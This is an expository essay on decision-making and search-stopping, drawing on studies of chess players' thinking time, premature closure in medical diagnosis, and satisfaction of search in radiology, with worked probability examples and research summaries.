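Tournament chess players choose how long to think about each move. Sunde, Zegners and Strittmatter (2022), in *Speed, Quality, and the Optimal Timing of Complex Decisions*, analysed more than 80,000 moves by players rated at least 2500, leaving out the first 15 moves of each game because players often memorize them. They used a chess program to measure the quality of each move, the complexity of the position and the gap between the best and second-best moves. Faster moves were better on average, even after they controlled for complexity, that gap and the time left on the clock. A later version, *Speed and quality of complex strategic decisions* (2026), reports the same result.

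The Neuroscience News headline *Thinking Longer Leads to Worse Decisions* makes a causal claim that the data cannot support. Suppose a grandmaster recognizes what to do in some positions, moves within two minutes and is right 95% of the time. In other positions, which a computer rates as equally difficult, she recognizes nothing. She would be right 50% of the time after two minutes and 65% after fifteen, so she takes fifteen. Her slow moves will be right less often than her fast ones, even though the extra thinking improved them on average.

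Sunde similarly takes a long think as a sign that the player finds the position hard, for reasons that a computer's measure of difficulty does not capture. If an experienced person took unusually long over what looks like a routine choice, she probably did not recognize the situation, and her answer deserves a second check. Telling her to hurry next time would be a mistake. Sunde and colleagues also found that, among moves that took equally long, those made with less time on the clock were worse.

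### Spending time where it is worth most

A player with ten minutes for a whole game has to decide which moves deserve them. Russek, Acosta‐Kane and colleagues (2025), in *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation*, tested how well people do this on 12.5 million online games. For each position, they had a chess program choose a move after looking one move ahead and again after looking 15 ahead. The value of thinking is the difference between the two moves in the player's chance of winning:

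value of thinking = chance of winning with the deeper choice − chance of winning with the quick choice

Searching more deeply is worth 40 percentage points to a player if it raises her chance of success from 50% to 90%, but nothing if it leads to the same move as a quick search.

Players thought longer about positions where thinking was worth more. In ten-minute games, they spent about 6.7 seconds longer on a position where thinking was worth 40 points than on one where it was worth nothing. In one-minute games, the gap was about 0.67 seconds. Stronger players matched their time more closely to the value of thinking, but the difference between skill levels was modest.

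A player can't know beforehand whether thinking will change her mind, so Russek and colleagues made a second estimate, based on how uncertain a quick look would leave her about the leading moves. It predicted thinking time better than the first. Players slowed down when several moves looked about equally good, even in positions where their first choice was already the best. The extra thinking didn't improve their move in those positions, but it was reasonable given what they knew at the time.

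Russek and colleagues measured the downside of thinking longer by calculating how players' chances of winning fell as their clocks ran down. Using a few seconds made little difference when plenty of time remained and much more when it was nearly gone. Because they did not infer this downside from how long people thought, they avoided choosing a value to fit the behaviour. A player who sensibly weighed the downside against the benefit of thinking would show the same general pattern as real players, spending more time on important positions and in longer games.

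Real players departed from the calculated policy in one respect. Under the policy, moves would have sped up within a game as the clock ran down, but people were slowest in the middle of the game and responded less to their remaining time. Memorized openings may explain the fast early moves. Russek and colleagues suggest that players may also learn a typical pace for each length of game and stick to it.

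The first of the four tests for telling a limit from a strategy is to change the value or cost of search. Chess players do better on this test than the ticket buyers who adjusted in the wrong direction. But a player can spend more time on important positions and still think for too long or too short a time about all of them.

People with no special training can also adjust how far they plan. In *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving* (2025), participants traced a path across a grid on their phones, collecting every gem without passing the same point twice. They could solve some puzzles by going to the nearest gem each time, but in others this led to a dead end, and they had to plan up to eight gems ahead. Participants tended to plan about as far ahead as each puzzle required.

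### When a familiar solution hides a better one

Thinking longer helps only if it turns up new options. Saariluoma gave chess masters positions with two forced checkmates, one familiar and one shorter, and they usually chose the familiar one. In an ordinary game this satisficing would be harmless, since a longer checkmate also wins.

In 2008, Merim Bilalić, Peter McLeod and Fernand Gobet asked players to find the shortest win in positions of this kind. Many experts saw the familiar solution and missed the shorter one. They were able to find the shorter win, because they did so when the researchers changed the position slightly to make the familiar solution fail. Psychologists call this the Einstellung effect, after a German word for a mental set or attitude.

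The players said they were still looking for something better, but eye-tracking showed that they kept looking at the squares relevant to the solution they already had. They had not decided to stop, and more time spent this way would have helped them little.

With the familiar solution on the board, experts did only about as well as players three standard deviations weaker normally do. That is a gap of 600 Elo points, at which the weaker player should expect to score only about 3% against the stronger. The effect shrank as skill increased, so skill protects against it, even though complete beginners cannot be affected because they don't know the familiar solution.

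This is a limit on attention that the player cannot notice, rather than a shortage of time or a sound decision to stop. When someone says that she looked hard for alternatives and found none, an observer should ask what those alternatives were. If they are all small variations on her first idea, she may not have searched much beyond it. The observer can also ask a colleague to look at the problem without hearing her first answer, since hearing it may lead the colleague to look in the same place.

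### General ability

Chess skill comes largely from experience with chess. Psychologists have also asked whether people with greater general ability search longer when a choice is unfamiliar. The abilities they measure include numeracy (skill with numbers and probabilities), working memory (holding information in mind while using it) and fluid intelligence (solving new kinds of problems).

In 2009, Edward Cokely and Colleen Kelley asked people to think aloud while choosing between gambles. Those who scored higher on tests of ability more often chose the gamble with the higher average value. They considered a larger number of simple points before choosing, but rarely multiplied each prize by its probability. For example, someone offered a 90% chance of a prize might also think of it as a 10% chance of getting nothing, or ask whether the larger prize was big enough to make up for its lower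 odds.

The number of such considerations helped explain the link between ability and better choices. So more able people searched more, but they still used simple rules. Their advantage resembles that of the four-in-a-row players who improved mainly by overlooking less.

More able people don't always search more. In a 2018 study of risky choices, *Numerate decision makers don't use more effortful strategies unless it pays*, Jakub Traczyk and colleagues found that more numerate people put in extra effort when the difference between the options was worth it and used simpler strategies when little was at stake. Averaging over both kinds of choice could hide this pattern.

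Someone who finds it harder to weigh each consideration has good reason to stop earlier, like the manager who reads applications slowly. These results therefore don't show that less able people stop too soon.

Based on evidence from chess, more capable people may search less when they can judge an option on sight. Someone who picks the team member who thinks longest as the most capable could therefore be picking the one who finds the problem hardest.

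### People who say they want the best

Another line of research treats maximizing as a personality trait. In 2002, Barry Schwartz and colleagues published a questionnaire of 13 statements about matters such as refusing to settle for second best, checking other television channels while watching a programme, and finding it hard to choose a gift. They called high scorers maximizers and low scorers satisficers. Across seven samples, high scorers reported less happiness and life satisfaction, and more depression and regret.

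A high score shows how someone describes herself, not whether she finds the best option or when she stops looking. A person can also aim for the best in one part of life and settle quickly in another, like a surgeon who compares every available technique but buys the first pair of shoes that fits.

In a study published in 2006, Sheena Iyengar, Rachael Wells and Schwartz followed students through their search for a first job. Students with high scores got starting salaries about 20% higher than students with low scores. But they were less satisfied with their jobs and felt worse during the search. They relied more on outside sources of information and thought more about options they had not taken.

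The study found that maximizers were paid more but felt worse. It is often quoted as proof that they do better, but that depends on what the students wanted, because salary is only one part of a job's value. A student who took a lower salary to live near her family may have made the better choice for herself. The researchers also did not assign students to search more or less, so ambition could have led to both higher maximizing scores and higher pay.

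Andrew Parker, Wändi Bruine de Bruin and Baruch Fischhoff reported less flattering results in 2007. People who described themselves as maximizers were more likely to depend on others when deciding, to avoid decisions and to feel regret. They had also experienced worse outcomes in life, such as mishaps that better decisions might have prevented. Differences in measured decision-making competence did not explain most of this link. To the researchers' surprise, maximizers were also more likely to say that they decided spontaneously, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the scale identifies people who search for a long time.

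Such puzzles arise partly because the questionnaire measures several things at once. In 2008, Gergana Nenkov and colleagues divided its statements into three groups, about holding high standards, searching for alternatives and finding decisions difficult. A person with very high standards who decides easily could have the same total score as someone with modest standards who agonizes over every choice, although only the second is likely to be unhappy about deciding.

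In the same year, Dalia Diab and colleagues tested a new scale that focused on the wish to choose the best. People who scored high on it were not especially unhappy. In 2016, Nathan Cheek and Schwartz proposed measuring the goal of choosing the best separately from the habit of searching through many alternatives, and treating difficulty in deciding as a possible result of maximizing rather than part of it.

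That distinction also matters when an employer wants someone who will not settle too soon. A candidate who says she never accepts second best has described her standards. The employer would learn more about how she searches by giving her a realistic problem and seeing how many different solutions she considers, what makes her stop, and whether she looks further when more is at stake.

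## Recognizing a diagnosis closed too early

Premature closure means accepting a diagnosis before doing enough to rule out the alternatives. It is harder to spot than a bad chess move, because no program can score every diagnosis a doctor might have made, and the doctor may never learn what happened to the patient.

Doctors usually think of a few possible diagnoses before they have all the facts, then use the patient's history, a physical examination and tests to check them. In 1988, Gruppen and colleagues found that primary care doctors had the correct diagnosis in mind in 78% of cases after learning only the main complaint. In a 2014 study by Pelaccia and colleagues, emergency doctors thought of 25% of their hypotheses before they met the patient and 75% in the first five minutes of the visit.

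An early idea is therefore normal and often right. The error is to stop checking it too soon. A doctor may skip the question or test that would have separated two diseases, or she may notice a finding that doesn't fit and explain it away. (Radiologists make a related error when they find one abnormality on an image and miss a second.)

### A patient with one swollen leg

A 72-year-old man with long-standing heart failure who comes to an emergency department short of breath may have worsening heart failure, or he may have a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs that can kill him. Ly, Shekelle and Song (2023), in *Evidence for Anchoring Bias During Physician Decision-Making*, studied 108,019 visits by patients like him to American veterans' hospitals. Doctors diagnosed a clot within 30 days of 1.1% of those visits.

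The doctor suspects heart failure and orders a blood test for it, which comes back high. Suppose the result is high in 80% of such patients, whether or not they have a clot. The chance of a clot is then still 1.1%, though the result may feel like confirmation of heart failure.

She then examines his legs and finds one calf swollen and painful. Heart failure tends to make both legs swell, while a clot that starts in a leg usually affects only that leg. Suppose 30% of patients with a clot in the lungs have this sign, and 3% of the others do. Of 10,000 patients, 110 have a clot, and 33 of them have the sign, as do about 297 of the 9,890 without a clot. His chance of having a clot is now 33 in 330, or 10%.

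Whether she should look further depends on how much harm a mistake would do. If missing a clot does 50 times as much harm as an unnecessary scan, and the scan finds every clot, she should order one when the chance of a clot is above about 2%. She could reasonably have stopped before she saw the leg, but not afterwards. If she treats him for heart failure without a scan, she will have closed the diagnosis too early, even though there is a 90% chance that he has no clot and that nobody will notice the mistake.

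### How often doctors stop too soon

In *Premature conclusions in diagnostic reasoning* (1985), Voytovich, Rippey and Suffredini asked medical students, residents (doctors in specialist training) and physicians to list the problems in three written cases. Premature closure was frequent and seemed equally common at every level of training.

Graber, Franklin and Gordon (2005), in *Diagnostic error in internal medicine*, investigated 100 diagnostic errors found through autopsies, quality checks and voluntary reports. Ninety of the errors had injured the patient, and 33 patients had died. They identified 548 contributing factors in 93 of the cases, from poor communication to faulty reasoning. Premature closure was the most common single cause, and the researchers rarely attributed errors to a lack of knowledge.

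This study cannot show how risky it is to stop at a first diagnosis, because it included only errors. Suppose doctors see 1,000 patients and get 10% of the diagnoses wrong, a typical estimate according to AHRQ PSNet, a US government website on patient safety. They stop at their first idea in 700 cases, of which 70 are wrong, and consider alternatives in the other 300, of which 30 are wrong. An investigator who looked only at the 100 errors would find that 70 followed an early stop, even though the error rate was 10% whether or not the doctors stopped early.

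Knowing the outcome can also change how a reviewer judges a doctor's reasoning. In 2017, Zwaan and colleagues asked experts on diagnostic error to look for biases in written cases with two equally likely diagnoses. The experts found twice as many biases when they learned that the doctor's diagnosis had been wrong, even though the doctor had done the same things. They also hardly agreed on which biases were present. Voytovich and colleagues' raters agreed well with each other, but they had the more concrete task of judging whether a written list was complete and precise.

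A reviewer with many labels for bias can apply several to one mistake. *A Cognitive Autopsy Approach Towards Explaining Diagnostic Failure* reports 168 instances of bias in 30 emergency cases, an average of five to six per case. Premature closure appeared in ten cases, alongside overlapping labels such as anchoring (relying too much on early information) and confirmation bias (looking mainly for support for an existing belief).

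In *Diagnostic errors by medical students*, Braun, Zwaan and colleagues (2017) recorded which test results 88 students opened in eight computer cases and asked them to explain each diagnosis, which gave more evidence about how each mistake happened. Of 304 errors, they attributed 10% to premature closure and 40% to inadequate knowledge or skills, such as being unable to read a heart tracing. Students know less than practising doctors, but Braun and colleagues suggest the 2005 investigation may also have mistaken some gaps in knowledge for premature closure.

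### Experiments with misleading information

In *Premature closure underlies bias in medical diagnosis in students* (2026), Al Essa, Schmidt and colleagues tried to observe early closure directly by timing how long people read. Fifty-eight fourth-year medical students in the United Arab Emirates diagnosed 12 written cases. Each case had three versions, with a distracting finding at the start, at the end or left out. Each student saw four cases in each version.

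One case described a 45-year-old lawyer with pain in his upper abdomen. He had cirrhosis, a scarring of the liver, but his operation for prostate cancer five years earlier could lead a student to diagnose a return of the cancer. The table shows average scores, with 1 point for a correct diagnosis and half a point for a partly correct one.

| Distracting finding | Accuracy | Chose the diagnosis it suggested | Reading time per word |
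|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.27 | 13% | 0.49 seconds |
| At the start | 0.11 | 33% | 0.44 seconds |
| At the end | 0.17 | 30% | 0.46 seconds |

Students read reliably faster only when the distracting finding came first. Their reading time fell by about 11%, or eight seconds on a 150-word case. They sped up most when reading the physical examination, which in the lawyer's case contained some of the best clues to cirrhosis.

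This fits premature closure, but Al Essa and colleagues caution that confirmation bias could produce the same pattern if students read on mainly to verify their first idea. The researchers had told the students to imagine a busy emergency room, work as quickly as possible and remember that "the first impression is often correct". These instructions may have made the effect larger.

Faster reading seems to explain only part of the loss in accuracy. Students who saw the distracting finding at the end had already read the rest of the case, yet they chose the diagnosis it suggested almost as often as students who saw it early. The difference in accuracy between the two versions was small enough to be due to chance.

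In his commentary *The stories the data can tell* (2026), Geoff Norman questions whether the students were biased at all. A previous cancer is a real reason to suspect cancer, and a computer that weighed all the evidence correctly would also raise its estimate. Norman confirmed this for the lawyer's case by having an AI system do the calculation. In cases chosen because the obvious answer is wrong, even a perfect reasoner will sometimes be misled. But a perfect reasoner would give the same answer wherever the finding appeared, and would ignore findings that are equally common in both diseases. When Phang, Ravani and colleagues added such findings to written cases in *Internal Medicine residents use heuristics to estimate disease probability* (2015), the odds that residents would diagnose the suggested disease nearly tripled.

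#### A wrong diagnosis from another doctor

In *Diagnostic Errors Induced by a Wrong a Priori Diagnosis*, Meyer, Filipovic and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned people to receive different information about the same patient, a mannequin with a simulated heart attack, voiced by an experienced physician. The patient told some participants that his family doctor had called his condition an emergency, and others that she suspected a pulmonary embolism. A third group, all students, heard the correct diagnosis.

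| What the patient reported | Students who were right | Physicians who were right |
|---|---|---|
| An emergency | 48 of 52 (92%) | 20 of 21 (95%) |
| A heart attack | 49 of 52 (94%) | Not tested |
| A pulmonary embolism | 14 of 52 (27%) | 15 of 23 (65%) |

The physicians were harder to mislead than the students, and most of those who were wrong still ordered a full heart tracing, which would probably have revealed the heart attack. Of the 23 physicians who heard the wrong diagnosis, 21 either reached the right one or ordered the tracing, compared with 28 of the 52 students who heard it. Meyer and colleagues ended the physicians' part of the trial early because the difference was already clear, and stopping early tends to exaggerate an effect.

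The misled students asked as many questions as those told only that it was an emergency, but had five minutes instead of four. Those who asked what the pain felt like and whether it spread were more likely to reach the right diagnosis, which an observer who only counted questions would have missed.

#### Labels in real emergency departments

Ly and colleagues looked for a similar effect in practice. They studied visits by patients with heart failure. Before the doctor saw the patient, a nurse recorded the reason for the visit, and in 4.1% of visits the nurse mentioned heart failure. After adjusting for measurable differences between patients, they found that doctors tested 8.8% of the patients whose heart failure the nurse had mentioned for a pulmonary embolism, compared with 13.4% of the others. When doctors did test patients in the first group, they did so about 15 minutes later than for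 the others.

Roughly the same share of both groups, 1.2% and 1.1%, turned out to have a clot within 30 days. But doctors found one during the first visit in only 0.08% of labelled patients, compared with 0.23% of the others. This suggests that the label delayed some diagnoses, though the evidence is thin because doctors found clots during only a few of the roughly 4,400 labelled visits.

The nurses did not assign the labels at random. Labelled patients had more severe heart failure and fewer known risk factors for a clot, and some may have told both the nurse and the doctor that their heart failure was acting up again. Labels also explain little of the overall delay. Even when patients had no label, doctors made about four out of five of these diagnoses after the first visit, although some of the clots may have formed later. Two of the researchers agreed that controlled experiments would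 be useful in their reply to critics, *Anchoring to a Diagnosis?* (Ly and Song, 2023).

### Haste or missing knowledge

Sherbino, Dore and colleagues (2012), in *The relationship between response time and diagnostic accuracy*, gave 75 Canadian medical graduates 25 written cases and found that quicker diagnoses were more often correct, with a correlation of −0.54 between time and accuracy. This is evidence against the idea that doctors close a diagnosis early because they are in a hurry, but it doesn't mean that thinking longer does harm. Doctors probably answer quickly when they recognize a disease, and in 19 of the 25 cases, those with more experience of the disease were more accurate.

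Telling doctors to slow down is a more direct test. In *The etiology of diagnostic errors* (Norman, Sherbino and colleagues, 2014), 96 residents diagnosed 20 cases as quickly as they could without making mistakes, while 108 others were told to be careful, thorough and reflective. The careful group took 89 seconds per case instead of 69, but its accuracy was nearly the same, at 45.0% compared with 44.5%. The two groups took the test in different years, so the comparison was not randomized. Pauses much longer than 20 seconds might also have a different effect.

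Khan, Mahboob and Ahmad (2022), in *Diagnostic Errors*, randomly gave 36 trainee surgeons either 15 or 30 minutes for ten cases. They also found no reliable difference, but the group with 30 minutes used only 16 seconds more per case. Extreme time pressure can do harm. In *Does time pressure have a negative effect on diagnostic accuracy?* (ALQahtani, Rotgans and Mamede, 2016), residents made more errors when the researchers kept telling them they were falling behind.

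A second look can help a great deal when it brings new information. In *Experienced physicians benefit from analyzing initial diagnostic hypotheses*, Bass, Geddes and colleagues (2013) asked nine kidney specialists with over ten years' experience to commit to a diagnosis after reading a brief description of each patient. The specialists then saw the rest of the case and analysed it. Their accuracy rose from 31% to 66%, while six less experienced doctors improved from 40% to 70%. The study had no control group, so it can't separate the effect of the analysis from that of the extra facts. But the results do show that experienced doctors can abandon a diagnosis after committing to it.

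Doctors gain much less from a second look that brings no new facts. In 2015, Monteiro and colleagues let residents reopen any case they had diagnosed. The cases they chose to reopen tended to be ones they had misdiagnosed, but they changed only 8% of their wrong diagnoses.

A diagnosis may seem to have been closed too early when the doctor lacked the knowledge to do better. A doctor cannot consider a disease she has never heard of or use a clue she doesn't understand. In Braun and colleagues' study, one student saw a positive bacterial stain but could not remember which germ it indicated, and settled for "infection". The patient had tuberculosis. Another ten minutes with the same facts would probably not have helped, though a reviewer who saw only the diagnosis might have thought the student had stopped too soon.

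Mamede, Goeijenbier and colleagues (2020), in *Specific Disease Knowledge as Predictor of Susceptibility to Availability Bias*, tested this explanation with 62 residents in Rotterdam. The residents first read about patients with certain diseases, then diagnosed new patients who looked similar but had something else. They then took a test on the findings that distinguish such diseases. In four misleading cases, residents with lower scores wrongly gave the earlier diagnosis an average of 0.97 times, compared with 0.35 for those with higher scores. Both groups spent about 79 seconds per case and had similar clinical experience, so neither speed nor experience explains the difference.

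This may be why Voytovich and colleagues found no improvement with training. An experienced doctor may still not know how to tell two particular diseases apart. But lack of knowledge is at most part of the explanation. In Meyer and colleagues' study, the misled students who got the diagnosis wrong had scored as well on a knowledge test as those who got it right. Many could list the typical symptoms of a heart attack on paper but did not ask the patient about them. They did not use what they knew, much like the chess experts who kept looking at the squares around a familiar checkmate.

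Overall, the evidence points to missing or unused knowledge more than to a shortage of time. Someone reviewing a missed diagnosis will therefore learn much more by asking whether the doctor knew which finding would have separated the two diseases, and whether she looked for it, than by asking how long she took.

### What helps

#### Reflection

Structured reflection gives a doctor specific things to check, whereas a general warning to be careful does not. She lists the findings that support her diagnosis, those that count against it, and those she would expect but has not found. She then does the same for each alternative. For the lawyer with abdominal pain, part of her list might look like this:

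| Finding | Fits cancer that has spread to the liver | Fits cirrhosis |
|---|---|---|
| Prostate cancer five years ago | Yes | No connection |
| Liver with an irregular surface | Yes | Yes |
| Years of heavy drinking | No connection | Yes |
| Spider-like blood vessels on the chest | No | Yes |

The liver's surface may seem to confirm the cancer, but it doesn't help her choose between the two. The blood vessels do.

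The specialists in Bass and colleagues' study used a similar procedure for half of their cases, so it contributed an unknown amount to their improvement from 31% to 66%. In a 2010 experiment by Mamede and colleagues, careful analysis helped residents only with complex cases and students only with simple ones. Residents probably didn't need help with the simple cases, and students probably didn't know enough to solve the complex ones.

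#### Checklists

Checklists of possible diseases seem to work better than checklists about biases. In 2013, Shimizu and colleagues found that medical students diagnosed more accurately when given a list of possible diseases for each case, but not when given a list of questions about their own reasoning. In a 2017 review, Norman, Monteiro and colleagues also concluded that teaching doctors to recognize biases does not reduce errors.

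Khan and colleagues found no reliable benefit from lists of possible diseases, but each group had only 18 trainees, who averaged about 3.5 errors in ten cases. Even if the lists had prevented one error per trainee, a trial that small would probably have missed the improvement.

#### Training on look-alike diseases

The best evidence for a remedy comes from *‘Immunising’ physicians against availability bias in diagnostic reasoning* (Mamede, de Carvalho-Filho and colleagues, 2020). In this experiment, 91 Brazilian residents spent up to two hours comparing diseases that look alike, then checked their answers against experts' answers. Some studied diseases that cause jaundice, and others studied causes of chronic diarrhoea.

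A week later, the researchers showed the residents a patient with one disease, followed by patients with similar symptoms but different diseases. Residents who had studied the relevant set of diseases scored 0.40 out of 1 on these misleading cases, compared with 0.24 for those who had studied the other set. Both groups of residents had practised the same method of reflection, so the difference came from knowing the particular diseases rather than from a general habit of being careful.

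Training made no reliable difference on cases where the researchers had not tried to mislead the doctors. The benefit in a hospital would therefore depend on how often doctors meet misleading cases. If one case in ten is misleading, the same improvement would raise overall accuracy by only 1.6 percentage points. Doctors would also need separate training for each group of diseases, and nobody has yet shown how long the benefit lasts beyond a week.

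## Continuing to look after the first finding: radiologists

A radiologist who finds a broken rib on a chest X-ray becomes more likely to miss a small tumour on the same image. Radiologists call this satisfaction of search. Her first finding may be entirely correct, which distinguishes this error from closing a diagnosis too early. Psychologists have reproduced the effect with students looking for letters on a screen, and often call it "subsequent search misses". According to a review by Adamo, Gereke and colleagues (2021), *From “satisfaction of search” to “subsequent search misses”*, it can account for up to a third of certain kinds of reading error.

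### Measuring the effect

In 1990, Kevin Berbaum and colleagues established the standard method for studying whether one finding makes radiologists miss another. They took X-rays with a real abnormality and made copies with an artificial nodule added. If radiologists find the real abnormality less often on the copies, the nodule must be the cause, because nothing else differs.

Many later researchers counted only the images on which the searcher found the more obvious target first, because they wanted to know what happens after a find. *A novel, unbiased approach to evaluating subsequent search misses* (Becker, Anderson and Brascamp, 2020) showed that this selection can produce an apparent effect where none exists.

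Suppose people find a faint target 65% of the time and an obvious one 90% of the time, and finding one doesn't affect finding the other. Of 1,000 images with both targets, they will find both on 585 and only the obvious one on 315. Suppose they find the obvious one first on 468 of the 585. A researcher who keeps only the images where the obvious target was found first has 468 + 315 = 783 images, and people found the faint target on 60% of them. This is five percentage points below 65%, even though finding the obvious target had no effect. The gap appears because the researcher excluded 117 images on which the faint target was easy enough to be found first, while the 65% includes easy cases like these.

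Becker and colleagues' correction is to work out what the researcher should expect if the first find does no harm:

expected rate = *af* / (*af* + 1 − *a*)

Here *a* is the rate of finding the faint target alone, and *f* is the share of double finds in which the obvious target came first. With *a* = 0.65 and *f* = 0.8, the expected rate is 60%, so a researcher who observes 60% has found no effect.

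When Becker and colleagues applied the correction to two of their own experiments, the effect disappeared from both. In another laboratory's data, it shrank by about half. Some radiology studies had found the effect without leaving out any cases, so the effect is probably real, though some published estimates are too large.

### Three explanations

The effect takes its name from the oldest explanation, from the 1960s, which is that once a radiologist has found something wrong, she feels that the image makes sense and stops looking. She may instead keep looking, but mainly for more of the same, so that finding a nodule primes her to see nodules and overlook fractures. Or the first finding may take up attention and memory that she needs for the rest of the image.

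All three explanations have some support. In a simulated baggage-screening task, people missed fewer second items when the two were identical, such as two pistols. They still missed some, so looking for more of the same can't be the whole explanation. People also find more second targets if the first one disappears once they have marked it, which suggests that it was occupying their attention or memory. But in *The Role of Working Memory in Dual-Target Visual Search* (Gorbunova, Kozlov and colleagues, 2019), people given an extra memory task during the search found second targets just as often.

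Only the first explanation involves a decision to stop. If the first finding distracts the radiologist or narrows what she notices, she may miss the tumour no matter how long she looks.

### What reading times show

If radiologists stop searching after they find one abnormality, they should finish sooner when an image has two. In 1991, Berbaum and colleagues timed radiologists reading chest X-rays with and without an added nodule. They found no significant difference in total reading time, although radiologists missed more of the real abnormalities when the nodule was present. In 1998, the same group tracked radiologists' eyes and found that they looked at the real abnormality for as long with the nodule as without it. Researchers widely took these results as evidence against early stopping.

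A later study by Berbaum's group showed that equal total viewing times can hide differences in where readers spend that time. In 2013, the group gave readers, mostly doctors in training, chest CT scans, which consist of many slices. When the researchers added a nodule, readers spent 9 seconds longer on the slices that contained it and 12 seconds less on all the others, so the total hardly changed.

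Eye-tracking suggests that early stopping is only part of the problem. In a 1995 study of chest X-rays, radiologists had looked directly at about 90% of the abnormalities they missed. They had not stopped searching before reaching these abnormalities, though some radiologists might have recognized them on a second look.

### Ghosts in the forest

In *Satisfaction of search*, Hollingworth, Niu and colleagues (2026) designed a task that resembles reading an X-ray but needs no medical training. They hid semi-transparent faces in photographs of forests and jungles, some where they stood out and others where they blended in. Searchers clicked on every face they found, reported whether it was happy or angry, and clicked an X when they had finished. They had an average of 30 seconds per image.

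| Searchers | Found the faint face when it was alone | Found it beside an obvious face |
|---|---|---|
| 60 lay people | 58.3% | 48.1% |
| 18 radiologists | 68.5% | 50.0% |

The effect remained in both groups after Becker and colleagues' correction. To see whether people stopped early, Hollingworth and colleagues subtracted the time lay searchers spent reporting faces. These searchers gave up after 16.5 seconds when they missed a lone faint face, but after only 12.8 seconds when they had found an obvious face and missed the faint one.

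People also differed in how long they kept looking after a find, from about 2 seconds to 21. Those who stopped soonest tended to lose the most when an obvious face was present. The correlation was modest (−0.32), so stopping time accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in the loss. Carelessness could cause both quick stopping and missed targets, but an earlier study with letters found that people who stopped sooner missed more second targets even after allowing for how well they sustained attention.

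The evidence on radiologists is thinner. Hollingworth and colleagues recruited them at a conference in Vienna and got fewer than half of the 40 people they needed for a reliable test. A programming error also prevented them from separating searching from reporting. The radiologists spent 27 seconds per image, almost all the time they had, compared with 19 for the lay searchers, so they may have stopped because of the time limit.

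Stopping sooner after a find may also have been partly sensible. Of every five images, one contained both kinds of face, two contained only an obvious face, one contained only a faint face and one contained neither. The chance that a faint face remained was therefore one in three after a searcher had found an obvious face and one in two if there was no obvious face, so searchers had more reason to continue when they had found nothing. Nobody told them these proportions, but the practice images, which came with feedback, also favoured searching longer after no find.

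### When moving on is sensible

Suppose 10% of patients with a certain abnormality have a second one, and each further ten seconds of looking gives the radiologist a 30% chance of finding it if it is there. Other patients are waiting, and ten seconds spent on the next scan would reveal something equally important 1% of the time. She should stay with the current scan as long as another ten seconds has more than a 1% chance of finding a second abnormality.

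| Extra time already spent | Chance that a second abnormality remains | Chance of finding it in the next 10 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | 10.0% | 3.0% |
| 10 seconds | 7.2% | 2.2% |
| 20 seconds | 5.2% | 1.5% |
| 30 seconds | 3.7% | 1.1% |
| 40 seconds | 2.6% | 0.8% |

She should look for another 40 seconds and then move on. By then she will have found 76% of the second abnormalities, and she will miss the other 24% despite stopping at the right time. She should move on at once if only 3% of such patients had a second abnormality, and keep looking for 80 seconds if 30% did.

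The first finding can change the odds of a second. A broken rib after a car crash makes other fractures more likely, so a radiologist who sees one should then search for longer than if she had found nothing. She should also continue for longer, 70 seconds instead of 40, if the second abnormality would be three times as important as whatever she might find on the next scan.

Animals looking for food also have to decide when to move on. Someone picking blueberries will gather the most by leaving a bush when it yields fewer berries per minute than the field as a whole. Wolfe (2016), in *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, warns that this habit could harm patients if a radiologist stopped looking for a cancer's spread because other cases were yielding more. A berry picker can make up for berries left behind if the next bush has plenty, but finding one patient's tumour does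 not help another patient whose tumour the radiologist missed.

### Whether searchers adjust to the odds

Researchers can test whether people have a sensible stopping strategy by changing how often second targets occur. In *A Bayesian Optimal Foraging Model of Human Visual Search*, Cain, Vul and colleagues (2012) gave separate groups displays in which the number of targets followed different patterns. People searched longer when they had reason to expect more targets, and they updated their expectations during each search. But they adjusted less than an ideal searcher would have, behaving as if the targets were spread more evenly across the displays than they were.

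Cary Stothart and James Brockmole asked people who had just found one target whether they expected another, and those who tended to say yes searched for longer. In ten experiments, Fleck, Samei and Mitroff (2010) also found that the effect depended on how common each kind of target was, expectations about the number of targets, and pressure from time limits and rewards. A strategy that responds to the odds fits these results better than a fixed limit on attention does. People could still do better, though, since the ideal searcher searches longer in some cases and less in others.

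Expectations can also be self-sustaining. In the experiment reported in *Great expectations* (Cox, Kravitz and Mitroff, 2021), every display contained one or two targets. The researchers told 45 students this, but told 39 others to expect "0, 1, or 2". After practice, nobody received feedback on accuracy. When a display had a single faint target, the second group found it 70% of the time, compared with 83% for the first group, and gave up sooner when they missed it. The gap lasted for all 297 displays. People who stop early don't see what they missed, so their low expectations seem correct. Radiologists face the same danger because they rarely get prompt feedback.

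The instructions made no difference to students' performance on displays with two targets. But students with high expectations were better at finding lone targets. This alone made their satisfaction-of-search effect much larger by one measure (25 percentage points compared with 8), so a larger effect can come from better searching.

### Whether experience helps

The same problem complicates the comparison between radiologists and lay people in the forest task. When an obvious face was present, the share of faint faces found fell by 18.5 percentage points for radiologists and 10.2 for lay searchers. Both groups found about half of the faint faces in those images, so the radiologists' drop was larger because they had found more of the faint faces when no obvious face was present. Their training may have taught them to search carefully but not to keep doing so after finding something, or it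 may not carry over from scans to forests.

In *Assessing satisfaction of search in virtual mammograms for experienced and novice searchers*, Adamo, Roque and colleagues (2023) asked 34 people with experience of breast imaging and 42 students to look for up to two lesions in simulated breast scans. Across both groups, people found 52.2% of lesions that appeared alone but only 29.6% of second lesions. Experience made no difference to the size of this drop, but it did change which lesions people missed. Students found 37% of second lesions that were the same type as the first and 19% of those that were a different type, while experienced readers found about 30% of each.

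These results probably understate the benefit of experience. The students did as well overall as the experienced readers, which would be very surprising with real mammograms. The simulated lesions were identical copies, so the students could learn what to look for during practice. The researchers also compared each second lesion with the same lesion on a matching image. According to Becker and colleagues, this method still exaggerates the effect.

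Experienced radiologists learn to look at less of an image. *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception* (Wu and Wolfe, 2019) describes a study in which they examined only 26% of the lung tissue on average, but that part contained 75% of the nodules. A short search by an expert is therefore not necessarily a mistake. But a radiologist's assurance that she checked everywhere is weak evidence that she did. People asked to mark where they had just looked in a picture did no better than when they guessed where someone else would have looked.

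### Remedies

To make radiologists search systematically, Berbaum and colleagues gave them a checklist and, in another experiment, had them say the checklist aloud. Neither reduced the effect. Asking radiologists to describe their search as they read did reduce it, perhaps because it made them more deliberate.

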